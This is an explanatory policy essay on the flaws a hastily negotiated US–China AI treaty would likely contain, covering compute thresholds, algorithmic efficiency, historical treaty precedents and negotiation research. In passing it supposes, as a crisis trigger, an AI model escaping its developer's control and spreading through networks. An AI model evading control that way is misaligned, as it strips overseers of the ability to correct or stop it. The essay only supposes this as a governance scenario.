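# Design flaws a rushed international AI agreement would be likely to contain

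## The agreement in question and where talks stand

In an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), states make commitments to one another about how they, and the companies under their jurisdiction, build and use AI systems. Such agreements range from loose statements of principle to treaties. The rushed agreement discussed here is so far hypothetical. It is a binding treaty among the states that develop the most advanced AI, above all the United States and China, which their diplomats write within weeks of a serious incident, such as a model escaping its developer's control or someone using AI to disable a country's power grid. Leaders would want to show quickly that they had acted, and the text they signed would probably have weaknesses. Its definitions might soon be outdated, some of its promises might be impossible to check, and it might favor the leading companies. It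 might also leave unclear what happens to models that anyone can download, and it might be very hard to change.

A treaty is binding under international law. A state that ratifies one (formally accepts it, usually with its legislature's approval) is obliged to the other parties to carry it out, and later governments remain bound unless they withdraw on the treaty's own terms. A summit communiqué creates no such obligation. But the parties to a treaty also hold one another to its wording, including any mistakes, which is one reason negotiators usually take their time. The 1991 START treaty, which limited US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, came after nine years of intermittent talks, according to a footnote in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model AI treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to stop the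 development of superintelligent AI.

### Basic concepts

Developers train a modern AI model by having computers adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well on its training data. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Its unit is the FLOP, one basic arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations used in training, and people often confuse it with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second.

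By a common rule of thumb, training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters reaches 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, after about 17 trillion tokens. MIRI's draft rates an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, at 990 trillion operations per second. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take one chip about 3,200 years and 100,000 chips about twelve days. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely work at their rated speed.

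A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. It is practical because a developer can estimate the figure before training begins. A capability threshold is a level of ability above which a rule applies, such as the ability to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Someone usually has to test a model to show that it has reached this level, which tends to happen only after the model or an early version of it exists.

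AI capability can increase without more training compute. As researchers find better methods, algorithmic efficiency improves, which means developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability. If efficiency doubles, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP to train takes half that. Developers can also get more out of a trained model by letting it calculate for longer on each problem. This uses more inference compute, the compute used to run a trained model, which a limit on training doesn't cover.

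An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer cannot take back the copies. Other companies keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet, which lets them watch how customers use the model and cut some of them off.

The remaining terms come from diplomacy. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping its commitments, whether through on-site inspectors, satellites or records of chip sales. Incumbents are the companies and states already ahead in AI when the agreement is signed. An amendment is a formal change to a treaty's text, which the parties must normally consent to and then ratify, much as they did the original. Some treaties also allow technical adjustment, a faster procedure for changing numbers, lists or definitions without reopening the whole text.

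### Diplomacy as of December 2026

No binding agreement limits the development of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. In September 2026, the United States and China committed to a dialogue about AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

The US-China agreement to hold AI talks came out of Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese government called the same talks an AI dialogue; "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which match closely apart from the name. Each government undertook to "exchange views on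 risks and benefits" and to establish a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The American text put the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese text "in November 2026". *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, covers the deal in two sentences.

Neither commitment restrains anyone, since a government could exchange views every month, report every accident promptly, and still let its companies train whatever they liked. In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026), the Associated Press judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs and described the Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement as light on details. More hopefully, it also reported that the two governments had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Wang Zichen,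 of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Such contacts could help considerably in a crisis negotiation, because officials who already know their counterparts will lose less time.

US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent gave some details of the plan in a speech on 10 November. He said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel would let each government alert the other directly to serious incidents. A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to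 EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). EconoTimes is a minor outlet, but the two published statements support its report, as neither defines an incident.

President Donald Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. That understanding is about weapons and does not restrict the training of models.

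Trump's position suggests he does not want a treaty. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He took a similar position in September, when he agreed to the alert channel but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times.

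The rivalry over hardware has meanwhile intensified. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described a warm meeting, with hand-holding and a brief hug, that left the disputes over chips and export controls unchanged. Export controls matter to any future treaty because each side would be asking the other for restraint while competing over the chips needed for large training runs.

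Neither government appears to have announced any result by 5 December from the dialogue session due in November. The session may have taken place quietly or been delayed.

The next occasion is the summit of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, on 14 and 15 December at Trump's golf resort near Miami. Trump has now said that Xi will attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). He does not expect the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, according to Scripps News' *Trump says he doesn't expect Putin to attend Florida G20 summit* (2026), though a senior Russian official will come. Putin had joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026), from the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit, called that meeting the first summit of the three countries.

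AI may well come up in Miami, and *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (Ceballos, 2026) reports that local experts think it could be a major topic. But the preparations suggest something more modest than a treaty. Sources told Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, that the United States had cut back the G20's agenda and saw the event as a setting for the two leaders to meet. According to the account AsiaOne carried, the issues left over from Shenzhen for that meeting are mainly about trade, including cuts in import duties and the fate of a tariff truce. A binding limit on AI development would be very surprising.

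If a serious incident happened this winter, negotiators would start with a new dialogue, an alert channel that might not be ready and no agreed text. They would also have to reverse the stated American position within days. A shock can bring about such a reversal, but diplomats would still have to draft the agreement, and they would probably use whatever wording was already circulating.

### Published drafts and the specimen agreement

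Researchers and campaigners have put some wording into circulation. Three proposals are the most relevant:

- Andrea Miotti's 2023 proposal would set a worldwide cap on the compute that anyone may use to train a model.
- The conditional AI safety treaty, a 2025 proposal, would require audits of models above a compute threshold and allow a pause if the risks proved unacceptable.
- MIRI's 2025 draft would ban the development of superintelligence outright and create an international agency to enforce the ban.

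These proposals come from outside government. MIRI's drafters describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law" and call their numerical limits guesses that need further study. They had thought about those limits for months, longer than a crisis conference could.

The specimen agreement below is invented, and no government or organisation has proposed it. Its five articles are the sort of thing that negotiators in a hurry could plausibly sign. The published drafts are too long, and in places too careful, to represent a rushed agreement, and a shorter text makes the weaknesses easier to see.

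> **The specimen agreement (an invented text)**
>
> Article 1. No party shall train an AI model with more than 10^26 FLOP.
>
> Article 2. No party shall develop AI able to improve itself without human direction.
>
> Article 3. Developers listed in the Annex may exceed the limit in Article 1 under the supervision of their own government.
>
> Article 4. The parties shall prevent the transfer of covered systems to non-parties.
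>
> Article 5. Amending this agreement requires the consensus of all parties.

Article 1 sets a ceiling on compute (the ceiling in MIRI's draft is a hundred times lower). Article 2 is aimed at a system that could do the research needed to build a better version of itself, and then repeat the process, without human direction. The Annex in Article 3 would be a list of named companies and laboratories, fixed on the day of signature. The non-parties in Article 4 are states that have not joined. Consensus in Article 5 means that a proposal passes only if no party objects.

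Each article has a suspected flaw:

| Article | Suspected flaw |
|---|---|
| 1. Training limit | The number stays fixed while algorithmic efficiency improves. |
| 2. Self-improvement ban | The ban depends on changing tests, and other parties may be unable to check compliance. |
| 3. Listed developers | The exemption favours incumbents. |
| 4. Transfer ban | "Covered systems" has no definition, and the status of open-weight models is unclear. |
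| 5. Amendment by consensus | Any one party can block a correction. |

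## What haste does to the text of a treaty

### How a deadline produces each flaw

Drafting a treaty involves hundreds of decisions, and negotiators with only a few weeks will make some of them carelessly and skip others. They would probably take shortcuts in predictable places. Each flaw in the specimen agreement matches one of these shortcuts.

Drafters in a hurry may copy the compute limit in Article 1 from existing rules, because working out how much compute makes a model dangerous could take months, and experts might still disagree at the end. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same figure, so diplomats could adopt it without much explanation. But those rules used the number to decide who had to report or publish safety information, whereas Article 1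 uses it as a ceiling. Both rules also required officials to review their definitions regularly. If drafters copy the number without the review requirement, the limit will stay the same while algorithmic efficiency improves.

Disputed terms take longer to negotiate than numbers. Suppose one delegation wants "covered systems" in Article 4 to include open-weight models and another does not. They could argue for weeks, or they could sign with the phrase undefined and each claim victory at home. Diplomats often do this deliberately and call it constructive ambiguity. It postpones the argument until someone publishes the weights of a powerful model. The phrase "without human direction" in Article 2 is similarly ambiguous. A company whose staff approved a research plan each Monday and left the rest to AI could claim that humans were directing the work.

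A ban can be written in one sentence, but an inspection system takes many pages because the parties have to settle who inspects which sites and how often, what the inspectors may copy, and how the host protects its military and commercial secrets. Someone then has to hire the inspectors and build their equipment. Negotiators in a hurry would probably drop all of this early, and the specimen agreement contains none of it.

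The choice of advisers would also affect the text. In the first weeks after an incident, many of the people who best understood the technology would work for the companies that built it. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, points out that private companies control most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures. Ministers would ask these companies for help, and an obvious request in return would be an exemption for supervised developers, like the one in Article 3. Smaller rivals and most of the world's governments might hear about the exemption only afterwards.

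Negotiators in a hurry would probably leave procedure until last. Leaders can announce a success without an amendment rule, and few journalists at a signing ceremony ask about one. A consensus rule is also easy to agree on, because no delegation risks being outvoted later. A tired conference could well adopt something like Article 5.

All this is plausible, but states could arrive at the same text without hurrying. A government that does not want inspectors may refuse them just as firmly however long the talks last. It therefore helps to ask whether another year of negotiation would remove each flaw.

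### Three agreements reached quickly

The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom negotiated the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty (also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty) in Moscow in ten days, from 15 to 25 July. They signed it on 5 August. The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground explosions unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders. This exception appears to fit the argument about haste, because underground tests were the ones that seemed to require inspectors. Distant instruments could confuse them with earthquakes.

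But the negotiating effort dated back to May 1955, according to the US State Department's account, reproduced in *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) follows the dispute over inspection through declassified American documents. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons (equivalent to 5,000 tons of TNT). They left unclear who would staff the posts and who would decide when an inspection was necessary. The governments then argued for years about the number of inspections. In the early 1960s the United States usually asked for 20 a year. It later lowered this to between eight and ten, and President John F. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. At the end of 1962 the Soviet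 leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suggested that he might accept two or three.

When the Moscow talks opened, Khrushchev ruled out even one on-site inspection. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) reports that he compared American assurances that inspectors would not spy to a cat's promise to eat the mice in a room and leave the bacon. The American delegates also tried to telephone Soviet geophysicists they knew who specialized in underground testing, but nobody answered. So the negotiators settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which the United States had already suggested in 1959, 1961 and 1962.

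The negotiators left out underground tests because long talks had failed to settle how to verify a ban on them, not because time was short. *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, from the JFK Library, explains that the omission removed the need for on-site inspections. The negotiators could then finish quickly. ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomats' recollections, attributes the short talks to nearly a decade of earlier deliberation. Diplomats negotiating after an AI incident would not have a decade of earlier work to draw on.

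The 1963 negotiators also narrowed their ban until it covered roughly what each side could check from a distance. Articles 1 and 2 of the specimen agreement are less careful, because they keep a broad ban and leave out the checking. An AI treaty on the 1963 pattern would restrict only activities that other parties could observe, which might mean dropping Article 2 altogether.

Kennedy won his military chiefs' support for the Limited Test Ban Treaty by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests, and testing continued underground for three more decades. Kimball and Boese write that the treaty reduced public pressure for a complete ban because it ended the most visible part of the arms race. Diplomats did not complete a comprehensive test ban until 1996, and it still has not entered into force. However, the superpowers did stop testing in the atmosphere, which was the main source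 of public fear.

The rest of the 1963 text gives mixed support to the argument about haste. Its central term is clear. The drafters banned weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion", and the acting US secretary of state, George Ball, explained that this included peaceful explosions because they were hard to distinguish from weapon tests. Negotiators can evidently avoid a definitional dispute in ten days by making the rule broader. The drafters also found time to write an amendment rule, although it requires a majority that includes all three founding governments. When other countries tried to extend the treaty to underground tests at a conference in 1991, the United States said it would block them. The evidence is stronger for the prediction about who gets consulted. France and China took no part in the negotiations, did not sign, and continued testing above ground until 1974 and 1980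 respectively.

The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* is an example of vague drafting. Governments adopted it in September 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl. The Soviet Union had not announced that accident for more than two days, by which time monitoring stations in Sweden had detected the fallout. The convention requires a state to notify others of an accident that might send radioactive material across a border, but only if the release "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The text sets no numerical threshold for "significance" and gives no outside body the power to decide. The government of the country where the accident happened therefore makes the first judgement, although it has the strongest reason to keep quiet.

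The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* is much more precise about places than about the severity of accidents. It lists the facilities and activities it covers, from "any nuclear reactor wherever located" to radioisotopes that generate power in space. This was easy because everyone already knew what a reactor was, but there was no common measure of an accident's severity yet. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, and a partner agency introduced their severity scale in 1990. Extra time might therefore have produced a sharper definition of severity, although governments might still have refused to let outsiders judge their accidents. The new alert channel between the United States and China also lacks such a definition.

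Resolution 1373 was the fastest of the three. The UN Security Council adopted it unanimously on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks of September 11, in a meeting that ran from 10:50 to 10:53 p.m. (United Nations, 2001). Unlike a treaty, a resolution of this kind binds every UN member without ratification, so the Council's fifteen members set rules for all 189. Among other things, states had to freeze terrorists' money and make it a crime to finance them.

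Drafters who copy under pressure can leave out the part that made the original text precise. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1373* (2001), for example, took much of its language on financing from the 1999 Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism but omitted the convention's working definition of terrorism. That definition covers acts intended to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or put pressure on a government. The resolution describes "any act of international terrorism" as a threat to peace without defining terrorism, so each government could apply the new duties to whomever its own law called a terrorist.

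Again, haste is not the whole explanation, because UN members were already negotiating a comprehensive convention on terrorism before the attacks and still had not agreed on a definition two decades later. The Council's handling of procedure is better evidence of the effect of haste. According to the UN Security Council's record of the vote, the Council created a committee to monitor compliance and told it to "delineate its tasks" and submit a work programme within 30 days. The Council thus postponed deciding how monitoring would work but set a deadline for the decision, whereas the specimen agreement sets no such deadlines.

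These three cases are a poor guide to how often haste produces a given flaw, because they are famous and all ended in agreement. Hurried talks that collapse leave no text to examine. The cases also don't test the prediction about copied numbers, because none of the texts depends on a numerical limit like the one in Article 1.

### Experiments on time pressure

*The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne, 1998) pooled earlier studies in a meta-analysis and found that negotiators under high time pressure made more concessions, cooperated more and were more likely to agree. The effect on their behaviour was stronger when the deadline was close or the negotiation simple, and weaker when the other side was inflexible and bargained hard.

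An emergency AI conference would have a close deadline, but the subject would be complex and at least one major power would probably bargain hard. The meta-analysis therefore supports only a modest expectation that urgency would bring concessions. It also measured only negotiators' behaviour and whether they reached a deal, so it provides no evidence about the quality of hurried agreements.

*Time pressure and closing of the mind in negotiation* (2003) reports two studies in which negotiators under time pressure thought less systematically, relied more on rules of thumb and reached less integrative agreements. An integrative agreement takes advantage of the parties' different priorities. For instance, one state might accept a lower training limit in exchange for stronger protection of its commercial secrets, and both could be better off than if they had met halfway on every issue. Finding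 such trades takes much more thought than adopting a familiar figure such as 10^26 operations, so these studies are probably the best experimental support for the idea that rushed drafters would copy numbers.

Other experiments suggest that a deadline might prevent an agreement altogether. *Time Pressure and the Development of Integrative Agreements in Bilateral Negotiations* (Carnevale and Lawler, 1986) found that high time pressure led to failed talks and poor outcomes only when negotiators were individualistic, meaning that each cared about their own result. *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation* reports another laboratory experiment, which used a game resembling chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both do badly if neither does. Time pressure made people less competitive when they were negotiating only for themselves, but led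 to more deadlock when they had to answer to constituents.

American and Chinese diplomats would each pursue national advantage and have to answer to their leaders. On this evidence, an urgent AI negotiation might be more likely to fail than the meta-analysis suggests. But laboratory negotiators, who are often students, have no lawyers or intelligence services to help them and don't have to live with the result for decades. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how tired individuals think than of how governments behave.

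### Ceasefires reached under outside pressure

Research on war, by contrast, deals with real governments and what happened years later, but it is mostly about pressure from outsiders rather than shortage of time.

*Making and Keeping Peace* (Werner and Yuen, 2005) found that "unnatural" ceasefires, which came about because of third-party pressure, were significantly more likely to fail. Ceasefires lasted longer after wars in which the battles had consistently gone one way, making the appropriate terms clearer to both sides. Werner and Yuen argue that a government has a reason to fight again if it expects to get better terms by doing so, and that monitoring and penalties often fail to outweigh that reason. If they are right, getting the terms right may matter more than enforcing them strictly.

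*Agreement without peace* (Beardsley, 2008) tested a related idea on international crises from 1918 to 2001. Mediators help the parties settle in the short run, but they may also create artificial incentives to accept the settlement. Once the mediator loses influence and the parties' demands change, the agreement can prove less durable than one the parties would have reached alone. *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) compared three styles of mediation in crises from the same period. Manipulation, in which the mediator uses leverage such as threats and rewards, contributed most to reaching formal agreements and ending the immediate crisis. Facilitation, in which the mediator mainly helps the parties communicate, did most to reduce tensions afterwards.

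The kind of pressure also seems to matter. *Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (Pechenkina 2019) compares similar ceasefires that began between 1914 and 2001, with and without outside pressure. Diplomatic pressure was associated with breakdown and military pressure with longer peace, while economic pressure had no long-run effect. Pechenkina argues that any pressure leaves at least one side unhappy with the terms, but that only the harshest kinds deter another war.

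The important similarity with AI is that the pressure for a deal would be temporary. After an incident, frightened voters and other governments would push Washington and Beijing towards one. No outside power could force either to keep it, so the pressure would be mostly diplomatic, which Pechenkina associates with agreements breaking down. As the fear faded, a government that expected to gain from faster AI development would want to revise the terms, much as a belligerent does when it expects to win the next round of fighting.

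The analogy has limits. A ceasefire fails when someone starts shooting, whereas an AI treaty could fail unnoticed, through a secret training run or a convenient reading of "covered systems". An AI incident might also change what governments want, and then their agreement would no longer be artificial. Beardsley's dissertation, *Politics by Means Other than War* (2006), explains that mediators do not enter crises at random. Before the United States mediated between Egypt and Israel at Camp David in 1978, the two had fought five wars and Egypt's president had already visited Jerusalem, so mediation may deserve less credit than it usually gets. Mediators in Congo's civil war from 1998 to 2002 faced seven states and several rebel groups, so their repeated failures do not prove that mediation is useless. Similarly, if a rushed AI treaty collapsed, the cause might be the rivalry behind it rather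 than the rush.

### The argument that crises help

Wilkinson and her colleagues at Chatham House are more hopeful about crises. In their view, slow diplomacy on AI is failing because the main powers do not want binding rules, and better-designed summits will not change that. The United States prefers to protect its industry from regulation, and China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. A severe shock could change these calculations until attention moved elsewhere. Leaders would have to decide quickly, and the officials and interest groups who normally block agreements would have less power to do so.

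If Wilkinson and colleagues are right, giving negotiators another year might mean they lose the agreement. The researchers expect a crisis to produce some kind of governance, whose quality depends on the institutions and expertise that existed beforehand.

Wilkinson and colleagues draw their evidence from three crises. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board, and regulators wrote the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. In 2017, malicious software called WannaCry locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. The attack led Britain to reorganise its response to cyberattacks, but it produced very little international governance because no institution had the authority or a plan. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts but left no strong system for handling the next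 global emergency. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that crises lead to lasting rules when they harm the major powers alike, when their causes are clear, and when legitimate authorities and working institutions already exist.

The 1986 convention supports them. Within months of Chernobyl, governments were able to negotiate at the IAEA, which had published voluntary guidelines on reporting such accidents in 1985. AI has no comparable agency. Some plausible AI incidents would also fit the other conditions poorly. An attack on one country's power grid would harm that country far more than its rivals, and investigators might argue for months about who was responsible and how much the AI had contributed. A model that escaped and spread through networks everywhere would fit better, since every major power would have reason to worry.

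The financial example is weaker support for haste than it first appears. Regulators published Basel III in December 2010, more than two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and finished the main revisions only in 2017. The crisis created the political will, but detailed drafting took much longer than a few weeks. The example also supports the prediction about who gets consulted. Poorer countries had little influence over the new financial rules, and Wilkinson and colleagues think this helped entrench inequalities that persist today.

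One recommendation is to prepare treaty text before a crisis, as American officials did for the 2016 Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases. Negotiators could then finish drafting sooner without having to think through every clause in two weeks.

### What another year would change

Slow negotiations produce some of these flaws too. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gives five nuclear powers a privileged position, though neither was written in an emergency. The table separates the flaws a careful AI treaty would probably still contain from those a rushed one adds. The division is a judgement based on the cases above, and reasonable people could place some entries differently.

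| Flaw | After another year of talks | What haste adds |
|---|---|---|
| Training limit goes out of date | Any fixed number would still age. | A copied figure with no date for review |
| Self-improvement ban is hard to test | Researchers might still lack a reliable test. | Wording that nobody has tried on real cases |
| Other parties cannot check compliance | States would still resist access to weights and training. | No simple measures either, such as exchanging records of chip sales |
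| Terms favour incumbents | Powerful states would still seek privileges. | A list of names drawn up with little outside advice |
| Scope over open-weight models is unclear | Negotiators could settle much of it, if they were willing to choose. | An undefined phrase that conceals the disagreement |
| Amendment is too hard | Founding states would still want a veto. | No quicker procedure for numbers and definitions |

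Haste seems to affect definitions and procedure most, and inspection least. The test-ban negotiators failed to agree on inspection after years of talks, while their successors in Moscow wrote a usable amendment rule, including vetoes, in ten days. If diplomats at an AI conference had one extra week, they would probably do better to spend it defining "covered systems" and setting a review date for the training limit than debating inspection, which they could not settle in a week.

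## Limits on computing power that go out of date

Article 1 of the specimen agreement limits training compute, but after an incident governments would care about what models can do. Training methods improve so quickly that by 2029 a limit set in 2026 could allow models its drafters meant to prevent.

### Why drafters would choose compute

Developers can estimate compute before training begins, and auditors can check the figure afterwards. The research group Epoch AI notes in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* that compute can also be compared across companies. Hardware is easier to control than ideas. Ansari points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that large training runs need physical sites that draw a lot of power, and that export controls can keep advanced chips from particular buyers.

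Compute thresholds are already in law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as subject to the same duties. The Commission can also change the threshold under Article 51(3), although Ansari notes that the act contains no formula for adjusting it automatically.

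California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", including later fine-tuning and other additional training. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026).

Proposals for treaties generally set lower thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), which proposes the conditional AI safety treaty, reviews them and reports thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25. Two of the drafts combine a ban with a lower threshold at which regulation begins: *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) and MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis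 and colleagues, 2025).

| Text | Threshold (FLOP) | Consequence above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Risk assessment and incident reporting |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Published safety information and incident reporting |
| Miotti's draft treaty | 10^21 | Regulation |
| | 10^24 | Ban |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring |
| | 10^24 | Ban |
| Specimen agreement | 10^26 | Ban, except for listed developers |

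Both drafts forbid training at a hundredth of the compute at which California's law starts to require paperwork.

The unit used to measure computing power can also go out of date. Miotti's draft defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers now do most of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, which are less precise and much faster. Read literally, his ban would cover very little of their training. The specimen agreement doesn't define its unit, and it drops the word "integer" that California uses, so a company that trained partly with whole-number arithmetic could claim that those operations did not count.

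### How stronger models fit under the same limit

The most familiar reason these limits go out of date is that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019, developers could match the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark 2012 image-recognition system, with 44 times less compute. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of roughly 1.7-fold a year. More recent estimates for language models are several times higher.

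Developers can also train an existing model further. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, they often reward it for working through hard problems step by step. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a later model that probably began as GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI thinks the added training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, although o1 also calculates for longer before it answers.

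Article 1 is unclear about how to count such additions. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 x 10^25 FLOP, and a year later another company adds 2 x 10^25. Together they have passed the limit, but neither has alone. California's law counts the later training, but a lawyer for the second company could argue that Article 1 does not.

A third way to get more ability from a given amount of compute is distillation, in which developers train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early student cited by Epoch AI, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities and needed only 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. Most rules count only the student's training run. Training on text written by other models raises a similar problem. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating such text took about a quarter of the pretraining budget. The EU AI Act counts this compute,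 while the 2023 US executive order did not. Under Article 1, developers could use a large model trained before the treaty took effect to train any number of smaller, legal models.

Finally, developers can use more compute when they run a model. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a MIRI fellowship project, estimates that a developer who cuts training compute tenfold needs about 25 times as much inference compute for the same performance. Its example, from GPQA Diamond, compares 1.6 million tokens with 111,300, a ratio of about 14. At either ratio, a developer with plenty of chips could use the extra compute on a few important problems, such as finding a flaw in a power company's software. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested models on a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. None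 completed it until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens.

However, extra inference compute cannot replace training compute indefinitely. Ruiloba Portilla found that performance levels off as inference compute increases, and that models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget. A limit on training compute therefore still restricts the best performance available at a given time, although that performance can rise while the limit stays the same.

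### A worked example for Article 1

The best-known recent estimate of algorithmic progress comes from researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then related a model's capability, C, to its training compute, F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from a given multiplication of compute, and b stands for the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differ in size but share the same methods. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives e^1.77, or about 6, so the compute developers needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of about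 six each year.

For Article 1, this means that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP on the day of signature takes 10^26 / 6^t FLOP after t years. The compute needed falls to 10^25 FLOP after about 15 months and to about 4.6 x 10^23 FLOP after three years. By then a developer could legally use more than 200 times the compute needed to build the kind of model that the limit originally stopped.

The estimate is very uncertain. Depending on the Llama family, Ho and colleagues estimate anything from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year. For the models with the most efficient methods, rather than the most capable models, their central estimate is ninefold a year, with a range from 3 to 40. The table shows how much the rate matters.

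| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (image recognition, 2012–2019) | 4.3 years | 2 x 10^25 |
| 3-fold (low end of the second estimate) | 25 months | 3.7 x 10^24 |
| 6-fold (main estimate) | 15 months | 4.6 x 10^23 |
| 9-fold (second estimate) | 13 months | 1.4 x 10^23 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the limit would be badly out of date within a decade, a short time for a treaty.

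The calculation assumes that the rate stays constant and is the same for small and large training runs. The second assumption is doubtful. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help large runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, one technique improves efficiency 1.1 times at 10^20 FLOP but fourfold at 10^25. If this is common, a developer working at 4.6 x 10^23 would miss some of the gains, and the true requirement after three years would be higher. But the calculation also leaves out distillation and extra inference, which would make the limit go out of date sooner, and it uses test scores as a substitute for dangerous abilities.

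The largest assumption is that research continues as before. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as depending partly on spending on compute, so a slowdown in compute also slows algorithmic progress. If they are right, a treaty that reduced the industry's total compute would make its own limit go out of date more slowly.

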